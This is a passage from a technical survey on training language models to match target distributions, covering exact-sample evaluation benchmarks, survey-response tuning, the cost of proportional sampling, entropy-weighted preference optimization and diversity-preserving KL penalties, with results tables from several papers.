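In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) chose targets they could sample from exactly. One type of target multiplies the reference model's probability of a response y by a number φ(y) between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's probability that a review has one star. To sample from this target exactly, they draw a response from the reference model and keep it with probability φ(y).

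Their other type of target is infilling, where the model must write a passage that leads into a given continuation. They generate a longer text with the reference model and cut it in two. The first part is then an exact sample from the target distribution, with the second part as the given continuation.

Exact samples also help to estimate Z. The average of log(P/π) over the policy's samples equals log Z minus the reverse KL, so it is a lower bound on log Z. The average over the target's samples equals log Z plus the forward KL, so it is an upper bound. For the three responses with scores of 5, 4 and 1, and a policy that samples them 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time, the bounds are 2.07 and 2.62, and the true value is 2.30. The gap of 0.56 is the symmetric KL from the previous section. The bounds tighten if each estimate averages the weights of many samples before taking the logarithm, with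 one exact sample in each set for the upper bound. Once log Z is known closely enough, both KLs can be calculated from the formulas above.

Zhao and colleagues used this approach to compare DPG, PPO and several versions of their own method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Their method writes many partial responses in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the others. A learned "twist" function estimates how promising each one is, and it can also guide ordinary generation by adjusting the next-token probabilities. The table lists reverse KL before forward KL, and includes the twist function they trained with their own contrastive loss.

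| Task | DPG | PPO | Contrastive twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | 0.72 / 0.57 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Infilling | 13.27 / 4.90 | 19.37 / 14.07 | 23.93 / 8.87 |

On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest reverse KL and the highest forward KL of the three methods, as expected from a method that minimizes reverse KL. On reviews, it has the highest KL in both directions, though its results varied a lot.

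A forward KL of 0.57 means a typical response from the target gets a little over half the probability it should. For infilling, DPG's forward KL of 4.90 means a typical response gets about 1/130 of the probability it should, even though the missing passage is only 15 tokens long. DPG had an advantage on this task because it trained on exact target samples, which makes its training ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

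The models, a 33-million-parameter model for simple stories and GPT-2 Medium for reviews, were small even for 2024. Exact samples also become scarce as targets get sharper. When Zhao and colleagues raised the toxicity classifier's probability to the tenth power, they had no exact samples. Exact samples are also scarce for standard RLHF with a small β, so these measurements cover only the less sharp targets.

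### PosteriorBench

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) made exact samples available on a much larger scale. Its aim is to study rare, unwanted behavior by language models, but the task is distribution matching. The target is the model's own distribution restricted to responses that show some behavior, such as profanity. This is the filtered target from earlier sections, and its Z is the probability of the behavior.

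They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts, one billion in all, with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Each response had at most 50 tokens. Simple text rules then labeled every response for seven behaviors:

- an em dash
- a Chinese character
- a mention of ChatGPT
- profanity
- a mention of goblins
- phrasing such as "it's not X, it's Y"
- a word repeated three or more times in a row

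For each behavior, the researchers picked the prompts with the lowest, median and highest probability among those that had at least 500 examples. This gave 21 tasks, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

For each task, a method builds a sampler, and the benchmark draws 1,024 responses from it. If fewer than 10 percent show the behavior, the sampler fails and gets the same very poor score as one that always returns the same response. If it passes, the benchmark estimates reverse KL from up to 128 of the sampler's responses that show the behavior, and forward KL from 250 exact samples set aside for the purpose. Each response's contribution to the forward KL is capped at 50 before averaging. The benchmark measures the compute used to build the sampler in inferences, counting one each for generating a response, computing its probability and taking a gradient step on it.

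The baseline, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exact samples, generates responses with the original model and trains on those that show the target behavior (hits). For the rarest behavior, each hit takes about 100,000 inferences. GFlowNet tuning, GDC, KL-DPG (which minimizes forward KL) and JS-DPG (which minimizes Jensen–Shannon divergence) should have an advantage because they sample from a policy that produces more hits as training goes on.

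None of the training methods from earlier work was more efficient than SFT. With small budgets, all the training methods mostly failed to reach the 10 percent hit rate. With larger budgets, almost every earlier method had higher forward and reverse KLs than SFT did with the same budget. The only partial exception was GFlowNet tuning, which had a lower reverse KL than SFT at its largest budget, but by less than one standard error.

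At about 500,000 inferences, SFT averaged a forward KL of 10.0 and a reverse KL of 17.2, and none of its 63 runs failed. GFlowNet tuning averaged 13.5 forward and 20.5 reverse, with 10 failed runs. GDC averaged 22.7 forward and 26.8 reverse, with 2 failed runs, and KL-DPG averaged 36.4 forward and 68.1 reverse, with 19 failed runs. JS-DPG's median hit rate was 2 percent, so more than half of its runs failed.

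At this budget, the earlier methods failed only on tasks with a probability below 1 percent, and most of the failures were on tasks below one in 10,000. These methods learn about the behavior only from the hits they happen to draw, and on the eight rarest tasks the original model produces fewer than one hit per 10,000 responses. SFT also has few hits to learn from, about four on the rarest task with a budget of 500,000, but it can train on them repeatedly until the hit rate passes 10 percent.

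### Scores on a common and a rare behavior

The table shows one run of each method on two tasks. In the first, the model has to use an em dash in a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*, which it does 2.5 percent of the time before training. In the second, it has to use profanity when asked about empathy for video game characters, which it does about once in 56,000 responses. Each training method had its largest budget, which for SFT was about four million inferences.

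| Method | Em dash: forward / reverse KL | Hit rate | Profanity: forward / reverse KL | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.4 / 0.3 | 18% | 6.7 / 6.6 | 16% |
| GFlowNet | 2.0 / 1.4 | 95% | 7.8 / 2.7 | 65% |
| GDC | 2.1 / 2.7 | 53% | 49.8 / 59.6 | 40% |
| JS-DPG | 6.8 / 6.8 | 32% | failed | 1% |
| KL-DPG | 6.9 / 8.2 | 35% | failed | 2% |
| A fixed instruction | 10.6 / 12.0 | 11% | 19.8 / 23.8 | 11% |

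SFT comes close to the target for the common behavior. For the rare one, a typical exact sample is still about 800 times less likely under the SFT model than under the target. GFlowNet tuning has a lower reverse KL than SFT on the rare task, so its hits are more realistic, but they cover less of the target. This may be partly because its replay buffer keeps the highest-reward responses found so far. Since the reward here is the original model's probability, these are the most ordinary hits.

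Both KLs compare the sampler's hits with the target and ignore its misses. That suits someone who can discard the misses, but a deployed model has to answer with whatever it samples. The forward KL of the whole policy is the forward KL of the hits plus −log of the hit rate, as with α-DPG at α = 0. On the em dash task, this total is 2.1 for SFT and 2.05 for GFlowNet tuning, nearly a tie. On profanity, it is 8.5 for SFT and 8.2 for GFlowNet tuning. SFT's hit rates are low partly because the benchmark selects for the lowest estimated reverse KL once more than 15 percent of a checkpoint's responses are hits. At 500,000 inferences, the median hit rates of 24 percent for SFT and 91 percent for GFlowNet tuning suggest a correction of about 1.3 in GFlowNet tuning's favor, which is less than SFT's average lead of 3.5. SFT's lead therefore seems real, but it would be smaller for a model that has to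 get each response right.

Xun and colleagues also checked whether their choices had put the earlier methods at a disadvantage. They tuned GDC, KL-DPG and GFlowNet tuning on two additional tasks, and compared the benchmark's rule for choosing a checkpoint with each method's own. On 12 of the tasks, GDC's forward KL was 22.7 with the benchmark's rule and 31 to 34 with its own. Lowering the required hit rate to 1 percent cut SFT's average KLs by more than half, but it turned few of the other methods' failed runs into successes, except for KL-DPG's.

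Xun and colleagues also used the corpus to test importance-sampling estimates of Z. In theory, an accurate estimate needs about exp(forward KL)/(hit rate) samples, with forward KL measured among hits. That is about 8 samples for GFlowNet tuning on the em dash task and about 360,000 for the fixed instruction. They used 960 samples for each of 4,968 samplers that had passed. Where 960 should have been enough, the median estimate was within 7 percent of the true value. Where it wasn't, the estimates were mostly too low, and an underestimate of Z makes the reverse KL look smaller than it is. Estimates from a policy's own samples therefore tend to understate its distance from the target most when that distance is large.

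### Which findings should carry over

PosteriorBench does not test graded preferences, because a response either shows the behavior or doesn't. The main tests use one 0.8-billion-parameter model and very short responses. Xun and colleagues tried prompting and activation steering, but not the training methods, on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

The results should apply most directly to training with a pass-or-fail checker, as in the Lean experiments with α-DPG, because the target has the same form. If the starting model solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts, DPG has the same shortage of correct answers as in the profanity task. Problems that the model already solves fairly often are more like the em dash task, where GDC and GFlowNet tuning came reasonably close to the target.

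The ranking of methods is less certain for graded rewards. A policy can learn from a gradually rising score before it produces a single excellent response, and PosteriorBench omits such scores by design. DPG's forward KLs of about 0.6 on reviews and 1.1 on toxic stories came from graded classifier probabilities, on targets much closer to the starting model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exact samples from the target is still a relevant baseline. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target is the reference-weighted one, a developer can draw these samples by keeping each response from the reference model with probability exp((r − 1)/β), where r is its reward. At β = 1, this keeps at least 37 percent of responses, so the baseline would take little compute. At β = 0.05, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used for summaries, a response with a reward of 0.5 is kept only once in 22,000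 tries. A more elaborate method that is claimed to match such a target efficiently should be compared with this baseline, at least where β is large enough to make the baseline practical.

Neither the baseline nor the measurement is available in this form for the preference-matching target. That target does not include the reference model's probability as a factor, so the acceptance probability would have to be proportional to exp(r)/π_ref(y). This ratio is enormous for a response with a tiny reference probability, and if all the ratios were scaled down to be at most 1, almost every ordinary response would be rejected.

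Longer responses probably make matching harder for all methods, since KL adds up over tokens. Xun and colleagues tested this with two behaviors that only a language-model judge could recognize, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, although the behaviors weren't especially rare. SFT reached the required hit rate only after overfitting its training examples.

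### Comparisons with people's answers

A policy could match its target perfectly and still differ from people if the reward model or the formula for the target is wrong. We found no direct test of whether a model trained with any of this report's objectives gives answers in the same proportions as people. Such tests are uncommon even outside this family of methods. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers audit misalignment but few try to align a model's output distribution with people's values. That paper trains on human values data with a known distribution of answers to each question.

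Several studies train models directly on people's answers, usually from surveys. This is a much easier problem because each answer is an exact sample from the target distribution, so the model can learn by ordinary supervised training, without a reward model. And if a question has only five options, the model's probabilities for all of them are easy to compute, so there is no unknown Z.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including opinion surveys, personal preferences and random draws. They trained three pretrained models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on series of answers to the same task. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the answers, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the answers' shares in the data.

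They tested the models on seven datasets from sources not used in training, most of them human responses, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real distribution. For comparison, a model that always gives the majority answer to a 70:30 question would score 0.12 with natural logarithms, or 0.17 in base 2. Four of the results for Gemma-3-12B were as follows:

| Dataset | Spectrum Tuning | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
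|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 0.083 | 0.126 | 0.347 |
| Global opinion surveys | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| Political opinions | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.436 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.185 |

Across all three models and seven datasets, the averages were 0.069 for Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. On the urn task, the instruction-tuned Llama did better than the pretrained one (0.086 against 0.124), although Sorensen and colleagues write that instruction-tuned models did worse on every task.

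The choice of data seems to matter as much as the loss. In a comparison with 3,900 training sequences, the same method reached 0.086 on the varied tasks and 0.111 on tasks that test knowledge or ability. The second figure is worse than the result without extra training.

These scores use only the relative probabilities of the valid answers. The pretrained models put about half their probability on valid answers, while models trained with Spectrum Tuning put more than 90 percent there, so the method's practical advantage is larger than the divergences suggest. The pretrained models are still a strong baseline, which complicates the case for removing the reference model from the target. On questions of opinion, a reference model's probabilities may contain useful information about how people's views differ. But the reference model in RLHF has usually had some instruction tuning and may have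 lost part of that information.

Survey studies report similar gains. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,362 questions and 70,000 pairs, each matching a population group with its answers. Training reduced the gap between the models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46 percent compared with baselines, and the improvement extended to new surveys and groups. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that models were reasonably accurate for new countries but less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training. That is a concern for preference matching, because a chat model constantly gets new questions.

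*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) is the study closest to this report's objectives. Its first phase of training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, from the model's option probabilities to the observed shares. With so few options, the sum can be computed in full, so the loss reflects a missing answer even if the model never samples it. But the training sets the probabilities of option labels such as 1 to 5, and a model that gets these right might still favor one side when it writes a paragraph of advice.

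### Proportions from pairwise preferences

Pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on the fraction of people who rank a response first, which is the smallest fraction who prefer it to any one alternative. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives each response a probability proportional to that limit. The policy's score is the lowest ratio, across all responses, of a response's probability to the fraction of people who rank it first. A score of 1 means exact proportionality, and a score of 0 means some group's favorite never appears.

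One experiment used real rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people, though the policy was only a table of 20 probabilities, not a language model. With 100,000 simulated comparisons drawn from these rankings, the method scored 0.49, while RLHF without a KL penalty and a Nash-equilibrium method both scored 0. However, the method's win rate against a random choice of movie was 60 percent, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. The paper also proves that with M options, no method that relies only on pairwise data can guarantee a score above 2/M for every possible population, which is 0.1 for 20 movies.

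The language-model experiments used simulated people. In one, Qwen2.5-3B learned to name a favorite color from comparisons of ten colors by 1,000 artificial evaluators. The proportional version scored 0.088, compared with 0.000 for DPO. Both scores are lower than naming a color uniformly at random would achieve. That would score at least 0.1, because each color would get a 10 percent share and no color can be the favorite of more than 100 percent of the evaluators. In the other, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences between responses that differed in expertise or style. The proportional version scored 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for DPO.

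*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward function with a distribution over several, chosen so that their disagreements about a pair of responses reflect people's disagreements. This distribution could describe the population better and so give a policy a better target, but researchers would still have to train the policy and check its outputs.

Researchers already have what they need for a direct test. They could take survey questions with known human answers, collect pairwise comparisons of the options from the same population, fit a reward model, and train a policy with PM RLHF, DPG or a balance loss. If each question had only a few options, they could compute the target exactly and compare it with both the human answers and the policy's. If people split 70:30, the target is 69:31 and the policy gives 95:5, the error comes from training.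 If the target is 95:5 and the policy matches it, the error comes from the reward model or the formula for the target.

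## What proportional sampling costs in output quality

Suppose training succeeds completely. A question has two possible answers, 70 percent of users want B and 30 percent want A, and the model gives B 70 percent of the time. If each user sees one answer and has no use for the other, the share of satisfied users is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent.

A model that always answers B satisfies 70 percent of users. If a share p of users want B and the model gives B with probability q, it satisfies pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of them. When a majority wants B, this share is highest at q = 1, as with expected reward in the 51:49 example. Proportional sampling sets q = p, which lowers the share by (1 − p)(2p − 1) from that maximum. The loss is 12 percentage points for a 70:30 split and at most 12.5 points for any split between two answers. With many answers it can approach 25 points, for example if half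 the users want the same answer and each of the others wants a different one.

### Showing more than one answer

If each user sees k independent samples, a user who wants B is disappointed only when all k are A. The share of satisfied users is then 0.7(1 − 0.3ᵏ) + 0.3(1 − 0.7ᵏ).

| Answers shown | Always B | 70:30 sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% |
| 4 | 70% | 92% |

With two samples and two possible answers, 70:30 happens to be the best sampling ratio. With four samples, the best policy gives B only 57 percent of the time and satisfies 94 percent of users. So the benefit of showing several answers supports variety, but not exact proportionality.

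Independent sampling is also an inefficient way to get variety, because two samples can both be A. Showing one A and one B satisfies both the people who prefer A and those who prefer B, and a single answer that names both options can too. Either approach works for a drink suggestion, but not when the user wants one short story or an agent has to take one action.

### Probability matching in people

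Psychologists call the same behavior in people probability matching. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on. The order is random, but one light comes on 70 percent of the time. Many people guess each light about as often as it comes on, which makes them right about 58 percent of the time. They would be right 70 percent of the time if they always guessed the more frequent light. Psychologists often treat this as a mistake, though some explain it as a search for a pattern, which would be reasonable if the sequence had one.

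For a language model, sampling in proportion to preference is a mistake only if the aim is to satisfy as many users as possible with one answer each. The aim is different when users see several samples, and in two other uses.

Simulating a population requires proportional sampling. If 70% of people prefer B and 30% prefer A, a researcher who wants 1,000 simulated survey respondents needs about 700 Bs and 300 As. Always answering B gives the best guess about each respondent, but the survey is useless because it shows nobody choosing A.

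The other argument for proportional sampling is fairness across many users. Suppose 70 percent of users want answer B and 30 percent want answer A. A model that always answers B satisfies every B user and no A user. Proportional sampling satisfies 70 percent of B users and 30 percent of A users, so A users gain 30 points and the more numerous B users lose 30. But this isn't equal treatment, since a 50:50 policy would satisfy half of each group. The fairness argument therefore needs a reason to prefer proportional shares to equal ones. It is also weaker when the model can ask which answer the user wants.

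### Separating the causes of lower quality

The 12-point loss comes from the target, which includes less preferred responses by design. The preference-matching target maximizes expected reward plus entropy, and always giving the best response earns the highest reward with zero entropy. The loss in expected reward therefore can't exceed the target's entropy. In the 70:30 example, the loss is 0.25 and the entropy is 0.61. Long responses can have an entropy above 100, so the limit allows a very large loss for them. If a checker removes wrong answers from the target, this loss disappears.

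A target can also include text that the reward model scores incorrectly. The unnatural text from plain PM RLHF may be an example. To fix this, the developer has to improve the reward model or restrict the target to natural text.

Imperfect training can lower output quality further. The target of α-DPG contains only correct proofs, so its trade-off between precision and coverage must come from how training approximates the target. But if the target itself is bad, imperfect training can improve the output.

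A developer who has exact samples from the target distribution could separate these sources of quality loss by asking people to rate the samples. If the samples have lower rewards than the best response and people agree with those scores, the loss comes from including less preferred responses. If people dislike samples that the reward model scores highly, the loss comes from errors in the reward model. If the exact samples are better than the trained model's output, the remaining loss comes from training. None of the language-model experiments below makes this comparison.

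### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

A developer may want some of the variety of proportional sampling without the full cost. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, offer a way to adjust this. They split the KL penalty of standard RLHF into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y)] − H(π).

Standard RLHF gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives entropy its own weight. With that weight written as Tβ, the objective is

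E[r(y)] + β E[log π_ref(y)] + Tβ H(π),

and the optimal policy is proportional to

[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]^(1/T).

This is the standard RLHF target with differences in log-probability divided by T, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature. It belongs to the family of targets that GX-Chen and colleagues derived. The reward has the right weight for preference matching when Tβ = 1, but the target still includes a factor of π_ref(y)^β. If β = 0.1 and the reference model produces B 10 percent of the time, a 70:30 preference for B gives B a 65 percent share instead of 70.

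SPL uses a modified version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and has the same optimum as standard RLHF. For a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, the loss is

−log σ(Tβ log[π(y)/π(y′)] − β log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]).

T = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and proportional sampling. They suggest that label noise may explain this, since random error may account for much of the 37 percent disagreement among raters in their chat data. Proportional sampling reproduces such errors, while favoring the majority corrects them. If the disagreement instead reflects real differences in taste, favoring the majority suppresses the minority's preferences.

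*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents H-DPO, which also adds an adjustable entropy weight to DPO but emphasizes controlling sharpness and improving mode-seeking. It reports that H-DPO beat DPO on various tasks with models based on Mistral-7B, including on pass@k in mathematics. The weight can therefore be useful for purposes other than proportional sampling, though the developer has to tune it for each task.

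### Comparison with sampling temperature

Developers can make a trained model's output more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over the next token and requires no training. SPL and H-DPO need to do better than raising the temperature to justify the extra work.

Slocum and colleagues tested SPL on Mistral-7B-Instruct with three measures of quality and three of diversity, which makes nine combinations. The quality measures were win rate against GPT-4, the score from a separate reward model, and closeness to the reference model. SPL traded off quality and diversity better than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine. They also tried DPO with top-k, top-p and min-p sampling, which remove unlikely tokens before each draw. SPL beat every sampling method in six of the nine combinations, so its advantage over these low-compute alternatives is less consistent.

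SPL's output also stayed mostly readable at a global temperature of 11, while DPO's became unintelligible at ordinary temperatures not far above 1. Slocum and colleagues point out that global temperature never changes which of two responses is more likely, so the best response remains the most likely one. The output can still be unreadable, because poor responses can far outnumber good ones.

Suppose a model begins with a sensible token 99 percent of the time, and that token has only one continuation. The other 1 percent of the time, it begins with a nonsense token that has 10,000 equally likely continuations. An ordinary temperature of 2 raises the share of nonsense to 9 percent. A global temperature of 2 raises it to 91 percent, even though the sensible response is still more likely than any other single response.

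SPL's exact optimum could therefore be less readable than DPO's output at the same ordinary temperature. The trained models probably stayed readable because they never got near that optimum. They were trained on about 40,000 comparisons between responses in a chat dataset, so the loss did not directly reward making gibberish more likely. The results support SPL as a training procedure but provide little evidence about the quality of its target.

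On multiple-choice questions, SPL models were better calibrated than DPO models. But when the answer is a single token, global and ordinary temperature have the same effect, so a developer could get much of this improvement without training. SPL models with T slightly above 1 were also more accurate. Temperature can't explain the higher accuracy, because it doesn't change which answer the model ranks first.

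H-DPO should be compared with standard DPO at DPO's best sampling temperature for the same task and number of attempts, because a win over DPO at another temperature is inconclusive.

### One attempt or many

The trade-off in the 70:30 example also appears when a model can try a problem several times. Suppose one model solves an easy problem 90 percent of the time and a hard one 0.1 percent of the time, while a more varied model solves them 60 and 2 percent of the time. The first model has the higher average pass@1, at 45 percent against 31. With 128 attempts, both almost certainly solve the easy problem, but the varied model solves the hard one 92 percent of the time and the first model 12 percent. Average pass@128 is 96 percent for the varied model and 56 percent for the first.

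Slocum and colleagues found this pattern on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, with a Mistral-7B model and up to 128 attempts per problem. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and models with a higher temperature, whether through SPL or in the ordinary way, did worse on a single attempt. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL with 128 attempts beat standard DPO by 10 percent and DPO with a higher temperature by 4 percent. SPL needed 106 attempts to match the higher-temperature DPO model's result with 128. The hardest problems are only part of a sample of 200, so SPL's advantage over ordinary temperature may come from a few problems.

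### Changing the penalty in reinforcement learning

In *The Choice of Divergence* (ICLR 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the loss of coverage that often accompanies training with a checker. Before training, they have the starting model attempt each problem eight times and separate the problems it solves nearly every time from the rest. On the harder problems, the model trains on reward alone. On the easier ones, a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon loss keeps it close to its original correct answers. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on stored answers, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal.

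They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the BIRD dataset to write database queries and also tested it on a second dataset, Spider. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, which has a similar purpose to pass@1 but is not the same measure.

| Method | BIRD greedy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
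| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon, all problems in both sets | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

GRPO raised greedy accuracy on BIRD by 16 points but lowered pass@16 by 7. The Jensen–Shannon version did better than GRPO on both measures, so preserving variety needn't lower accuracy relative to an ordinary training run. Putting all problems in both sets, as in the last row, raised pass@16 on BIRD by 4 points compared with the split version but lowered greedy accuracy by 5.

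The effect of the choice of divergence is less clear. Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results on BIRD, and forward KL was better only on Spider. The reverse-KL baseline seems to apply its penalty to problems the model is still learning, while the new method applies its loss to problems the model has mastered. Rehearsing old answers may therefore matter more than the direction of the KL.

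Li and colleagues averaged pass@k over seven mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average was 65.4 percent before training, 67.7 with GRPO and 70.7 with the Jensen–Shannon version. Training lowered Llama's average from 55.1 percent to 54.4 with forward KL, 54.2 with Jensen–Shannon and 51.8 with GRPO.

This method preserves diversity, but it doesn't define one target distribution for the whole task, and on the harder problems nothing sets the proportions of correct answers.

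### Keeping the proportions of correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from August 2026, does state a target. Its method, CoKL, penalizes only changes in the relative proportions of correct answers. If Z is the policy's chance of a correct answer, and the superscript + means that only correct answers count, the ideal objective is

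Z − β KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺).

Both terms reach their best values when every answer is correct and the correct answers keep their reference proportions. α-DPG also uses this filtered target.

An ordinary KL penalty also pulls the policy back toward the reference model's wrong answers. The paper derives exact formulas for the resulting loss of accuracy. If the reference model is right 10 percent of the time and β = 0.1, the best policy is right 99.96 percent of the time under a reverse-KL penalty but only 91 percent under a forward-KL penalty. Forward KL lowers accuracy more because it makes the policy cover the reference model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. CoKL removes this loss of accuracy from the ideal objective at any β.

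A small simulated task had 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for each type of input. At similar accuracy, CoKL stayed closer to the reference proportions than the other penalties and covered more of the correct actions. The experiment measured matching error directly, but not in a language model.

In the language-model experiments, which have a different purpose, three Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on chat, with CoKL applied only to stored mathematics problems. The table gives mathematics accuracy, averaged over eight samples per problem, and then chat reward.

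| Model | Before chat training | GRPO, no penalty | Replay of correct answers | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.9 / −12.9 | 4.1 / 74.0 | 36.8 / 69.3 | 36.4 / 74.4 |
| 1.7B | 58.6 / −8.9 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 52.5 / 38.1 |
| 4B | 69.8 / −5.1 | 56.0 / 49.1 | 62.2 / 51.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

CoKL greatly reduced forgetting compared with GRPO, but so did replaying correct answers. Its advantage over replay is mostly in the chat reward and nearly vanishes for the largest model. An average over eight samples estimates pass@1, so these results don't show whether CoKL improves pass@k. The guarantee about the optimum doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that the reward and penalty cover the same problems, but here the reward came from chat.

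### Several successful routes for an agent

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) also states a target, but only over a small set of observed actions. Its method, Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), is for agents that complete tasks in a series of steps, such as shopping on a website. DDO returns to a point in a successful attempt, has a larger model try other actions from there, and records which ones lead to success.

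Among successful actions, the target odds are the square root of the reference model's odds. If one action is 100 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is 10 times as likely under the target. DDO trains the model to match these odds and uses a DPO-style loss to make successful actions more likely relative to failed ones.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two simple game environments, BabyAI and BabaIsAI, and on the shopping task WebShop. They measured success rate and strategy coverage, which is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. They also compared DDO with DPO at several sampling temperatures:

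| Method | Temperature | Success | Strategy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 60% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| DDO | 0.6 | 76% | 0.40 |

They conclude that a higher temperature raises coverage but lowers success. But when DPO's temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.5, its success fell by only one point, while its coverage rose almost to DDO's level. DDO has a clearer advantage in success rate, which also raises its coverage score because failed attempts count as zero. Dividing average coverage by average success gives about 0.53 distinct strategies per success for DDO and 0.58 for DPO at a temperature of 1.5, so DDO's successes don't seem to be more varied.

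A higher success rate shows that training toward a more varied target needn't reduce performance on a single attempt. As with FlowRL's accuracy gains in mathematics, it isn't evidence that the model reached its target proportions. The variety may also have practical value. On BabyAI, when the researchers replaced one action in a successful attempt with another, the model trained with DDO still completed the task 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent for the model trained with DPO.

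The choice of target also made some difference. On BabyAI, the square-root target gave a success rate of 92 percent and strategy coverage of 0.52, while the target that kept the reference proportions gave 90 percent and 0.42. The flattest target, which gave all successful actions equal shares, as MARA does for responses above its threshold, gave 87 percent and 0.48, so it wasn't the best for variety either.
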